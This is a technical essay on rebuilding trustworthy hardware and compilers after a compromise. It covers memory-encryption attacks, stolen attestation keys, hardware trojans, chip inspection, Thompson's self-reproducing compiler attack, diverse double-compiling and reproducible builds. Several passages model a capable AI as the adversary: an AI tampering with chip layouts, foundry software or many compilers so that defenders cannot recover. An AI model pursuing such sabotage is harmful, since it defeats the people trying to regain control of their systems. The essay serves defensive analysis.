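Some server processors encrypt a customer's memory so that even the cloud company running the server should be unable to read it. This is called confidential computing, and the customer relies on attestation to confirm that the protection is on. In 2025, researchers broke this protection with two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The Battering RAM team built theirs for about $50, and the TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000.

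*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data written to the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. TEE.fail's interposer records the encrypted traffic, and repeated values reveal what the processor is computing. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory location, which lets the attacker bypass the protection.

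TEE.fail extracted an Intel provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys. This was the most damaging result for recovery because anyone who holds the key can produce a valid attestation report for a computer with no protection. Intel and AMD can't fully fix the weakness with an update because the encryption circuit is inside the processor. An older Intel design for consumer PCs resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption on every write.

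An attacker needs physical access to fit an interposer, so *TEE Anchor* treats machines in guarded data centers as harder to attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) builds on the same idea by giving customers evidence that their virtual machine is running in a data center rather than on a server in an attacker's possession. This evidence is useful only if the data center's staff and records are trustworthy.

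*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, so restricting physical access would not have stopped them. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. They then used weak access controls to read the secret from the chip's fuses, where the factory had stored it. AMD's chips combine this secret with their firmware version to make an attestation key, so that a chip with outdated firmware cannot pass as an updated one. An attacker who has the secret can compute the key for any version and sign a false report of fully updated firmware.

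### Replacing a root across the whole industry

If an attacker stole a root key shared by most of the world's PCs, each of those PCs would need a new key. The closest precedent for replacing keys on that scale came in June 2026, when Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, began to expire.

According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the computer's manufacturer usually holds the Platform Key, which authorizes changes to the Key Exchange Keys (KEKs). Microsoft and the manufacturers hold the KEKs and use them to change the lists of approved signers (db) and blocked signers (dbx). Microsoft's KEK expired on June 24 and the certificate behind most Linux boot loaders on June 27, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026). Other certificates remained valid until October.

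Nothing dramatic seemed to have happened by the next day, according to *It's dead, Jim!* by Steve (2026), a Debian Linux developer. Since May, volunteers had approved 21 new versions of the Linux boot loader, and Microsoft had signed some of them within a day. Many carry signatures from both the old and new certificates, so they start on both old and new machines.

The lack of disruption is weak evidence that the Secure Boot certificates were successfully replaced, because computers without the new ones also keep working. Debian (2026) explains that firmware is not supposed to enforce the expiry dates, since an attacker could turn back any clock in a PC. But a computer left on the old certificates can't receive new protections for the boot process, including additions to the blocked list, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026).

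Some computers will stay in that state. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (Edge, 2025) quotes the maintainer of the main Linux firmware update service, who put the success rate at about 98% for KEK updates and 99% for db updates. At 98%, an organization with 10,000 machines would have 200 failures to fix by hand. One manufacturer had lost the private half of its Platform Key and so could not authorize a new KEK in the normal way. Digital Citizen's *Windows Secure Boot certificate updates are still rolling out* reports that Dell did not plan to supply the firmware for computers whose support ended before 2026, and that HP excluded some models from 2018 or earlier. There seems to be no public count of how many PCs have the new certificates.

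The updates also broke some working machines. Windows can lock a disk's encryption key to the values in the TPM's registers, and changing the approved list changes those values. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reports that HP firmware issued in April left some business laptops unable to start or repeatedly prompting for a recovery key.

This replacement was planned, and the old keys were still secret. Microsoft had created the new certificates by 2023, three years ahead. The old keys authorized the new ones, and the updates traveled over ordinary networks. If the old keys had been stolen, the attacker could use them to approve its own boot loaders, so someone might have to install the new keys at each machine. Firmware ignores expiry dates, so a stolen key would keep working until defenders blocked it, and the updated block list would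 have to reach every device. In 2025 Binarly found that one of the two official copies of that list had lacked some entries for more than six months.

### Open designs and owner-controlled keys

Some newer roots of trust have public designs. OpenTitan, a project that Google started in 2019 with the British nonprofit lowRISC, publishes the circuit designs and firmware of a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded, is a block of circuitry that chip makers build into data-center processors, where it measures the first firmware the processor runs. Outsiders can look for flaws in either design, so an error like AMD's reuse of an example key would be much harder to overlook.

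Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and checking a finished chip against its design is difficult. The design of the rest of the processor around a Caliptra block is usually not public. The manufacturer may also still load each chip's secrets and sign its certificate. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could forge attestation reports from Caliptra chips without altering the chips.

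Owners can reduce their dependence on vendors by using their own keys. On many PCs, an administrator can delete the installed Secure Boot keys from the setup menu, add a Platform Key made on an offline computer, and sign only the boot loaders the organization uses. The computer will then reject a hostile boot loader signed with a stolen Microsoft key. Linux users commenting on Edge's article thought few people do this. Replacing the keys takes work at every machine, and removing Microsoft's certificates can stop a graphics card from starting, because Microsoft signs the card's boot program. The owner can approve that program by its hash.

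OpenTitan and Caliptra extend owner control to firmware that runs earlier in the boot process. On an ordinary PC with Boot Guard, the manufacturer's key still authenticates the firmware that enforces the owner's choices, so someone who holds the manufacturer's key can replace that firmware.

Attestation can work without the vendor's certificate. Staff could connect to each computer in person, read its TPM's public key and record it in their own register. They would then accept only attestation reports signed by a key in that register, and someone who had stolen the vendor's certificate-signing key could not add to it. This method still fails if the chip leaks its private key or the maker kept a copy.

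### Agreement between vendors

Defenders who cannot fully trust any vendor might require several to agree, for instance by running the same calculation on machines with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and accepting only matching results. Suppose each vendor has a 10% chance of being compromised, and an attacker needs to control enough vendors to get a false result accepted. The last column adds a 5% chance that one attacker has compromised all three together. All figures are invented.

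| Rule for accepting a result | Chance of a false result if failures are independent | With a 5% chance of a joint compromise |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor is enough | 10% | 14.5% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 5.1% |

If the vendors fail independently, requiring all three to agree makes a false result a hundred times less likely than relying on one. It makes a false result only about three times less likely if there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has compromised all of them together, and adding vendors that the same attack would reach can't bring the probability below 5%. Requiring agreement also makes sabotage easier, because an attacker who controls any one vendor could block every result. With independent failures, the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 27%.

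The failures so far have often affected more than one vendor. AMI's test keys appeared in products from competing makers, on both x86 and Arm processors. TEE.fail worked against Intel and AMD because both use the same kind of memory encryption. Competing chip companies also buy design software from the same few suppliers and use some of the same factories.

Failures would be even less independent if the attacker were a capable AI, because its copies could attack every vendor at once. A technique that worked on one vendor's signing servers might also work on another's, so different brand names would be poor evidence that the products would fail independently.

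Differences in age may be better evidence. An AI that first gained access in 2026 could not have altered a chip that has been in a drawer since 2015, whoever made it. The chip may still contain ordinary flaws or an older implant from someone else, and the AI may since have stolen its maker's keys. Defenders could address the stolen keys by registering the chip's own key in person. The AI would then find it hard to fake a match between an old machine and a new one from a different maker, because it would need both an exploitable flaw in the old machine and control of the new one.

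## Building computers from hardware that can be inspected

Even if a chip is old and its key was registered in person, nobody has looked inside it. Defenders would have a firmer starting point if they could compare a computer's circuits with its design. They can do this for very simple machines and partly for some modern chips.

### Where an attacker can alter a chip

Engineers describe a circuit in a language much like a programming language. Software turns the description into a list of connected logic gates, chooses a place for each gate and draws the wires between them. The resulting layout file contains every shape on the chip. A foundry, or chip factory, turns those shapes into masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon. The chips are then packaged, tested and shipped.

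A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, write that someone could also swap a finished chip for an altered copy during shipping. At the time, they knew of no hardware trojan outside academic research.

An attacker can alter a chip's layout without entering the factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who intercepts the layout file on its way to the foundry or breaks into the foundry's file storage. An AI that acts only through networks could do either, and normal production would then copy the change into every chip.

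Factory tests look for manufacturing defects by feeding in chosen inputs and checking the outputs. They can't try every input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A trojan can stay inactive until it receives an input that no tester is likely to try.

Testers can also compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a "golden chip", one known to be unaltered. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements typically miss trojans smaller than 0.01% to 0.1% of the design.

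### Two trojans that pass the usual tests

Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a gate, work because the factory adds impurities called dopants to parts of the silicon. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the type of dopant in a few places can make a gate always output 1 without altering the wires or the other shapes that inspectors normally examine.

They applied this to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts one random 128-bit value with another. Their trojan fixes all the bits of one value and all but 32 bits of the other, which leaves 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible outputs instead of 2^128. An attacker who knows the fixed bits could try every possibility and recover keys made with the generator. The output still passes NIST's statistical tests, because encryption makes even predictable input look random. The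 chip's built-in self-test checks only a short checksum, so the attacker can choose fixed bits that produce the expected one.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (*A2*, 2016) added the second trojan, also called A2, to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. A small capacitor gains a little charge each time a particular wire switches on or off. Ordinary programs rarely use that wire, so the charge leaks away. A specially written program switches the wire many times rapidly, which fills the capacitor and gives the program full control of the processor.

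The A2 attack needs as little as one added gate and took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. A version built from ordinary digital logic needed 91 cells, the standard blocks designers use to build a chip. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. In the team's simulations of two versions of the trigger, the one that used more power drew about half a microwatt. The processor used roughly 40,000 times as much when running programs, so power measurements would be unlikely to reveal the trigger.

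### Comparing a chip with its design file

Inspectors can look for added or replaced cells directly. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. A red team created ten differences between each chip and its design file. A blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the file.

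| Process | Cells | Differences found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

One person could check 360 false alarms by eye. The three misses are more serious, and all were cells that the red team had replaced with different ones.

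Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in 2026. Their software compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell, which show up as bright dots. It found all 40 differences but produced many more false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

But the red team had chosen its replacements at random, and a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions and identical dot patterns. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as passing a signal on and reversing it. In a processor design that they did not manufacture, swapping two such cells gave every program full privileges.

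Designers can make any swap visible by avoiding the look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013%.

The inspection destroys the chip, so the remaining chips can be trusted only if they match the one inspected. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker altered the masks, because every chip made from them would carry the change. It is much weaker if the attacker swapped chips during shipping. If one chip in a hundred had been replaced, a defender who destroyed 50 would have about a 60% chance of seeing only genuine ones. Large chips also take a long time to inspect. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about five months to photograph 100 square millimeters.

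A match also proves little if the design file is compromised. Yang, Puschner, Dorschel and their respective colleagues all assumed the design was clean when it was sent to the foundry. If an AI had altered the software that places the gates, the finished chip could match its file and still contain a trojan.

Defenders would then have to search the design itself, where automatic detectors do poorly. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that leading machine-learning detectors failed to find trojan-like patterns inserted into designs of realistic size. The patterns were harmless imitations, so real trojans might be easier or harder to spot.

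### Looking through the back of a packaged chip

The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a way to inspect the actual chip someone will use. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes the method, which uses infrared LEDs to light the back of the chip and a digital camera with its infrared filter removed. It works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths just above 1,000 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can still faintly detect. The chip can be inspected on a finished circuit board, as long as its packaging leaves its back exposed.

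Each pixel in Huang's images covers one to two micrometers. A typical gate on a 28 nm chip is smaller, so IRIS can show blocks of memory and large areas of logic but not individual gates. It also can't detect dopant changes.

Huang proposes combining infrared inspection with self-tests. A trojan could defeat a self-test alone by using extra circuitry to fake the right answers. But if the test's result depends on enough of the chip's internal state, that circuitry has to be large, and infrared inspection could reveal it. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm, though an experiment would have to confirm this.

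The method could also help with the memory-filling tests described earlier, which fail if a device has memory that the verifier doesn't know about. Without inspection, an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory in a chip and activate it with a secret sequence of commands. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, estimates that inspection reduces the amount that could be hidden to a few dozen bytes on a 22 nm chip. Even a home-built setup can count the memory blocks, but the sharpest images in the post came from a very expensive laser microscope.

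### Computers built from simple parts

At the other extreme, defenders could build a processor with every connection visible. *Turning a Bag of Transistors Into a Computer* describes a processor that one hobbyist made from more than 2,000 separate transistors. Its main memory, however, is an Arduino, a small computer board with its own modern chip.

Simple 1970s-style logic chips are more practical. Gigatron's *Breadboard color computer from TTL* describes an 8-bit machine whose processor uses 34 of these chips, with 930 gates in total. Most of the chips contain no more than 10 to 20 gates, so a person could test some of them with every possible input. They could also check the wiring between chips with a meter. The Gigatron runs at 6.3 MHz, carries out one instruction per clock cycle and has 32 KB of memory.

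A larger machine of this type can run a real operating system. Magic-1, described in *Homebrew CPU*, has more than 200 logic chips and runs Minix 2, a small Unix-like system, for several users at once. It has also served web pages. But its C compiler runs on another computer, which could put implants into Magic-1's programs if it had been tampered with.

Memory is the weak point of these machines. The Gigatron's processor has several thousand transistors, but 32 KB of ordinary memory needs more than a million, all inside a chip that nobody can check by eye. A memory chip is simpler in function than a processor, and defenders can test it by writing patterns and reading them back. They could also buy chips from several makers and compare their behavior, or use old stock.

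### Reprogrammable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with thousands of identical logic cells that its owner can connect into almost any circuit, including a processor. The manufacturer can't predict which cell will do what, so it is harder to design a trojan that targets a particular part of the owner's circuit. Kumari (2014), in *nasty attack vector to consider*, gives this as the reasoning behind a project that used FPGAs to protect cryptographic keys.

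Owners can strengthen this by choosing the placement at random for each device. Suppose a trojan corrupts one cell out of 100,000, and the attacker wants to hit the cell that records whether a program has full privileges. With uniformly random placement, the chance of hitting that cell is one in 100,000. An attacker who corrupted 1,000 cells would have a 1% chance, but would probably cause visible faults elsewhere.

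Random placement doesn't protect the parts that every design uses, such as the circuit that loads the owner's configuration and the pins that carry data in and out. The owner also needs software to calculate the placement, and a compromised copy would have the full layout.

An FPGA gives much more computing power than separate logic chips. In a test that bunnie studios published in March 2026, an open processor called VexRiscv used about 4,600 logic cells and ran at 100 MHz. Huang's Precursor, a handheld device for keeping secrets, also runs its processor on an FPGA and has 16 MB of working memory. Its operating system is Xous, a small system that Huang helped write. Makers rarely publish transistor counts for FPGAs, and most of the transistors provide flexibility that a given design doesn't use.

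### Old processes and open manufacturing kits

Chips with large features are easier to inspect. An ordinary microscope can show the transistors of an opened MOS 6502, a 1975 processor with a few thousand transistors that runs at about 1 MHz and can use 64 KB of memory. 10maurycy10 points out in *Designing a Discrete Transistor Computer* that this static view doesn't show the chip computing.

Anyone can now have a chip made on somewhat newer processes, from 180 to 130 nm, whose design kits are public. A design kit contains the cells used in a layout and the rules the layout must follow, so inspectors can know what each cell should look like. Scaling from Huang's figures gives a gate height of about five thousandths of a millimeter at 180 nm, or several pixels in an infrared image.

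This route nearly closed in early 2025, when Efabless shut down. The company had organized production runs in which many customers split the cost of one set of masks. Halfacree, in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, quotes the company as attributing the shutdown to "funding challenges". Tiny Tapeout, which combines hundreds of small designs on one chip, had one batch waiting for packaging and another still at the foundry, according to its *Efabless shuts down*. It had most of the stranded designs made again at IHP, a German foundry, but told customers that those chips were on loan and could go only to the EU and Switzerland (Tiny Tapeout, 2025).

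Two new companies have since filled the gap. Former Efabless staff started ChipFoundry, which restored access to the American foundry SkyWater. According to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry's runs go ahead only if customers fill at least half the places. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* reports that the other company, wafer.space, charged $7,000 for 1,000 chips when it launched, about ten times as many chips as Tiny Tapeout got from SkyWater. Tiny Tapeout lists seven runs of its own for 2026, using three foundries' processes, in *FOSSCOMM 2026* (2026).

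These chips take months to arrive. wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* gives December 16, 2026 as the deadline for designs in its current 180 nm run and promises chips in the second quarter of 2027. Its largest standard chip has about 13 square millimeters for circuits. At the density of Intel's Pentium III, another 180 nm chip, that area would hold about 3 million transistors, including those used for memory. Tiny Tapeout's *ttsky25b submitted* (2025) reports that one of the 316 designs in a 130 nm run was a complete processor system that could run a small version of Linux.

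Huang's latest chip, the Baochip-1x, gives up some openness for speed. According to bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, it has a 350 MHz VexRiscv processor, four smaller processors, 2 MB of working memory and 4 MB of permanent storage. The working memory alone needs about 100 million transistors. The chip runs Xous, and its packaging allows infrared inspection. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) lists a board that uses the chip at $9.50.

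Huang could afford to make the Baochip-1x because Crossbar let him put the open processors in spare space on its own chip. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chip on a 22 nm process whose design kit is closed. The source code is public for every part that the Baochip-1x uses to compute, but not for the main data bus, the USB connection circuit or the power regulators. Huang compares these to wires, whose output should match their input, and concedes that they could contain back doors. The chip also contains Crossbar's closed Arm processor, so users must trust that this processor stays switched off.

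Publishing the code has already helped. One reader of the post noticed that Crossbar's encryption circuit seemed to use an outdated defense against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Huang thought the reader was probably right, and Crossbar published a response. Huang estimates that fully open chips that can compete on price are more than a decade away.

### How long a small machine needs to compile a compiler

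Defenders would want these machines to rebuild other software, starting with a compiler. If the job takes N instructions, each instruction takes c clock cycles and the clock runs at f cycles per second, the time is

t = N × c / f

Suppose a small compiler has 20,000 lines of source code, and compiling each line takes 10,000 instructions on a 32-bit processor, so N is 200 million. For a large modern compiler, suppose N is 10 trillion. The FPGA and the Baochip-1x might average two cycles per instruction. The Gigatron might need 50, because it handles numbers 8 bits at a time and would have to interpret any newly loaded program, as its native programs are kept in read-only memory. The clock speeds are real, but the other figures are assumptions.

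| Machine | Clock speed | Small compiler | Large compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigatron | 6.3 MHz | 26 minutes | 2.5 years |
| VexRiscv on an FPGA | 100 MHz | 4 seconds | 2.3 days |
| Baochip-1x | 350 MHz | 1 second | 16 hours |

Even the slowest machine is fast enough for the small compiler, but memory is an obstacle. At 30 characters a line, the source code alone would take up 600 KB, about 18 times the Gigatron's memory, so the machine would have to keep moving data to and from external storage. If this made the job 100 times slower, it would take almost two days, which is still acceptable for something defenders need to do only a few times. The storage device would need inspection too, because it probably has its own firmware. None of the three machines has the hundreds of megabytes of memory that a large modern compiler needs.

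### Tools that depend on computers

The factory's equipment raises the recovery problem again because it depends on computers. They run the layout software, the machines that write the masks, the lithography machines that print them onto silicon and the equipment that tests the chips. Computers also run the electron microscope and compare its images. Becker and colleagues raised the same difficulty when they asked how anyone would get a golden chip. Extra circuits for detecting trojans don't solve it, because the foundry could alter those too.

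Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defense is possible against an attacker with unlimited control of the foundry. An attacker with less control would have to get past several measures.

One option is to use equipment from before the last clean date, such as logic chips made in 1985 and a microscope with a glass eyepiece. A person can examine large features through the eyepiece without a digital camera. Old layout software on an old computer could produce a new design, although the work would be slow and limited to simple chips.

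Defenders can also let suspect tools do the hard work of chip design and check the result on a simpler machine. Chip companies already have programs that turn a finished layout back into a list of gates. An independently written version, running on a trusted computer, could produce this list and compare it with the original design. Checking the manufactured chip takes more computing. Puschner and colleagues' software needed two to five hours per chip, so a machine 100 times slower would need one to three weeks, if it had enough memory.

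The third measure is to have unrelated foundries make the same open design and compare their chips, as with the comparison between vendors. This test would probably miss a trojan that waits for a secret trigger.

Cutting the factory off from outside networks would make a precise attack harder. An implant in a lithography machine would have to identify on its own which of millions of shapes to alter in a design it had never seen. But an AI with access to the factory's computers could study each design first. Isolation therefore helps only if defenders have already removed the AI from the factory, or if the implant is too small to contain much intelligence.

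These measures could be combined by starting with the simplest machine and using each one to check the next. A computer built from old logic chips could check the configuration of an FPGA, and the FPGA could then check the layout of a 180 nm chip. Nobody seems to have completed such a chain. The first steps need only parts that hobbyists already use, but the later ones need a working foundry, and each new chip takes months to make.

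## Compilers that hide their own tampering, and how to test for them

Even after defenders have inspected a computer's circuits, they need a compiler they can trust, since reading a program's source code does not reveal what a tampered compiler adds. Recompiling the compiler from clean source may not help, because the tampered compiler does the recompiling and can put the same implant in its replacement.

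### How the tampering survives

Karger and Schell (1974) described this attack in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, after studying Multics, an early operating system, for the US Air Force. Most of the Multics core was written in the language PL/1. An intruder could alter the PL/1 compiler to add a secret way in whenever it compiled part of the core. The compiler was also written in PL/1, so the altered compiler could add the same alteration to its next version. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as a simpler implant, which works out to less than $20,000.

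Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, made the idea famous in a lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, credited an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker writes a program that prints its own source code. The same trick works in English: *Write this text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction again. A program of this kind can carry extra code and reproduce that too.
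2. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognizes the login program and makes it accept a second password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
3. The attacker adds code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both changes, using the trick from stage 1. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and restores the original source.

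From then on, all the source code is clean but the installed compiler is not:

| Clean source given to the compiler | What comes out |
|---|---|
| Login program | A login program that accepts the second password |
| Compiler | A compiler with both changes |
| Any other program | A correct program |

Compilers that nobody has tampered with also contain information that is missing from their source. Thompson's example was the vertical tab, which C programmers write as \v and which has the character code 11. Someone has to type the number 11 into the compiler's source once and compile it. After that, the source can define \v as \v, and only the compiled file contains the number.

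### Thompson's trial and later attacks

Thompson tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs in the 1970s. In 2023 Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked for the code and published it in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. The code has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script, and its file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975.

Cox ran the code on an emulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. The altered compiler produced another altered compiler from clean source. That second compiler added the secret password to the login program, even though the login source was also clean. Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler.

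In the original trial, Thompson induced PWB, another group at Bell Labs, to copy the altered compiler. A bug that a more careful attacker would have tested for made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the implant stopped reproducing. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* says there is no evidence that the group recognized this as an attack.

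The best-known compiler attack by criminals was simpler. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone apps. The copy added malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, to the apps it built. The security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps, including WeChat. The attackers did not need Thompson's third stage, because developers download Xcode already compiled. Installing Apple's genuine version would have stopped the infection of new apps.

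Wheeler also repeats a programmer's anecdote from a question-and-answer site about a former graduate student who had altered a university's compiler so that the change survived recompilation. Cox thinks attackers rarely need this method because there are much easier ways to tamper with software. But an AI that expected defenders to rebuild everything from source would have more reason to use it.

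### Diverse double-compiling

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to expose this kind of tampering. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned the suggestion into a detailed test and proved that it works under stated assumptions. It involves four files:

- c_A is the suspect compiler, in machine code.
- s_A is the source code that c_A supposedly came from.
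- s_P is the source code of the parent compiler, the one that supposedly compiled s_A. Many compilers compile themselves, in which case s_P and s_A are the same.
- c_T is an independent compiler that can compile s_P.

If c(s) means the result of running compiler c on source s, the test is:

1. Compute stage1 = c_T(s_P).
2. Compute stage2 = stage1(s_A).
3. Compare stage2 with c_A, bit for bit.

The files can match even though different compilers normally turn the same source into different machine code. Suppose two C compilers each compile a program that prints the value of 2 + 2. The two compiled programs will differ, but both will print 4. In the test, the compiled program is itself a compiler, and its output is another program. The parent compiler and stage1 both come from s_P, so they should behave alike even though their machine code differs. When they compile s_A, they should produce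 identical files.

A match shows that c_A corresponds to its source. If c_T compiles s_P correctly, stage1 does what s_P specifies. Stage1 then compiles s_A correctly, so stage2 does exactly what s_A specifies. If c_A is identical to stage2, it does the same, however it was made.

That conclusion depends on these assumptions:

- c_T compiles s_P correctly. It may have bugs or even implants, as long as they don't affect this one job.
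- s_P describes a compiler that can compile s_A correctly.
- The computers carry out both compilations faithfully, and nobody swaps the results.
- The comparison is honest, the source files are the ones people reviewed, and the copy of c_A is the one people actually run.

An untampered compiler can pass only if three more things are true. The parent compiler must have made c_A from s_A, the parent must match s_P, and s_P must describe a compiler that gives the same output for the same input on all the computers involved. Wheeler's remaining formal assumptions are definitions. A theorem-proving program found the proofs, and a separate program checked them.

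A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is false, and the cause may be harmless. Wheeler therefore recommends first repeating the original build with the original tools. If that doesn't reproduce c_A, some detail of the build is missing. A tampered compiler can pass this preliminary check, so the full test is still necessary.

### What happened with real compilers

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used compiler GCC as c_T. The files didn't match. After a long search, he found a bug that made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary, and two bytes that tcc saved without setting their value. Once he worked around both problems, the files were identical.

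The Lisp test used two versions of a small compiler written by another researcher, one correct and one deliberately tampered with. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the correct version but not the tampered one, and the differences showed that the tampered compiler checked for a login program. This was the only demonstration that used a hostile compiler, and Wheeler knew beforehand which version had been tampered with.

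The largest test covered the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as the trusted compiler, c_T. Wheeler had to build the suspect copy himself, because Fedora, a version of Linux, had not recorded enough detail for anyone to recreate its copy. The files differed at first because GCC's build scripts reused part of an earlier stage, although the manual said they rebuilt it. After he corrected the scripts, the files matched bit for bit.

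The GCC test did not cover the operating system, or the assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. An implant could hide in any of these. Wheeler's remedy is to treat them as part of the compiler under test, c_A, and compile their source as well, which takes more work but follows the same steps.

### Reproducible builds

Defenders can make a similar comparison for any program with a reproducible build. Anyone can compile the published source with the same tools and check that the result is identical to the published file. This would expose an implant like SUNSPOT that was present on only one build server.

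Many builds fail this check for reasons other than tampering. Compilers and packaging tools often copy the date, time zone, user name or folder name into their output. Some use random numbers, or run several tasks at once and write the results in whatever order they finish. Wheeler reports that some Java compilers sorted part of their output by memory address, which can change on every run. Programmers fix such problems one at a time. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates this work, maintains a tool that exposes hidden differences by varying how files are presented to a build, and another that shows where two files differ.

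Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has gone further than most. Since May 9, 2026, it has blocked new packages from its next release if nobody can reproduce them, as well as updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced the policy and said there would be exceptions. That month, Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of builds were reproduced on each type of processor.

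Coverage elsewhere is lower. Reproducible Builds summarizes a study of 12,180 popular releases of Python packages, in which two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. The researchers' own software, which ignores differences it classifies as harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source. This helps find mistakes, but an attacker could try to hide code in the differences the software ignores.

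Builds can also stop being reproducible as they age. In another study, 83% of 18,904 Android app versions that had once been reproducible could still be built, and 94% of those builds were identical to the originals, so about 78% were still reproducible. Most of the failures came from missing components that the apps depended on. Defenders who want to rebuild old software after an attack therefore need to archive those components along with the source.

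Most users will never rebuild anything, so they must rely on others who do. Reproducible Builds (2026) provides rebuilderd, which monitors Linux distributions' official packages and tries to rebuild them. Another tool, repro-threshold, announced on the project's mailing list, connects rebuilders' results to Debian's package installer.

An installer could, for example, accept a package only if at least three of five independent rebuilders got the published hash. An attacker who had altered the package would then need to control three rebuilders. If even one rebuilder gets a different hash, that still deserves investigation, because it may be the only one the attacker doesn't control.

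### An attacker who alters many compilers

Independent rebuilders do not protect against a tampered compiler that they all use. According to heise online's *Debian 14*, Debian's rule requires the same source to produce identical results in the same build environment. If the shared compiler carries an implant, a hundred rebuilders could all produce the same infected file.

Diverse double-compiling can fail in a similar way. If c_T carries the same implant as c_A, it can put the implant into stage1, which then puts it into stage2, so stage2 matches c_A.

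Wheeler thought an attacker would find this extremely difficult. The implants would have to produce exactly the same result, and each altered compiler would have to recognize all the others. With 20 compilers, that makes 400 combinations, counting each compiler's recognition of itself. Defenders can also choose c_T after the attack, or use a compiler they have kept secret. This argument is strong if the attacker is a small human team. It is weaker if the attacker is an AI that could write and test hundreds of combinations, although the AI would still have to reach every compiler that defenders might choose.

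How much a match is worth depends on how likely c_T is to carry the same implant. Let p be the chance, before the test, that c_A is infected, and q the chance that an infected c_A would pass because c_T has a matching implant. If a clean c_A always passes, then

P(infected | match) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The table uses p = 50% and invented values of q.

| Choice of c_T | q | Chance that c_A is infected after a match |
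|---|---|---|
| Another current compiler on the same network | 90% | 47% |
| A current compiler by different authors, on a different type of processor | 50% | 33% |
| A compiler from a disc sealed 20 years ago, on a computer of the same age | 1% | 1% |

Using two compilers by different authors helps if they share no code and neither was used to build the other. Using different versions of one compiler provides weaker evidence. For example, volunteers tested GNU Mes, a small compiler for rebuilding other software, on three Linux distributions and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed the test but noted that all three had used versions of GCC and many of the same system components.

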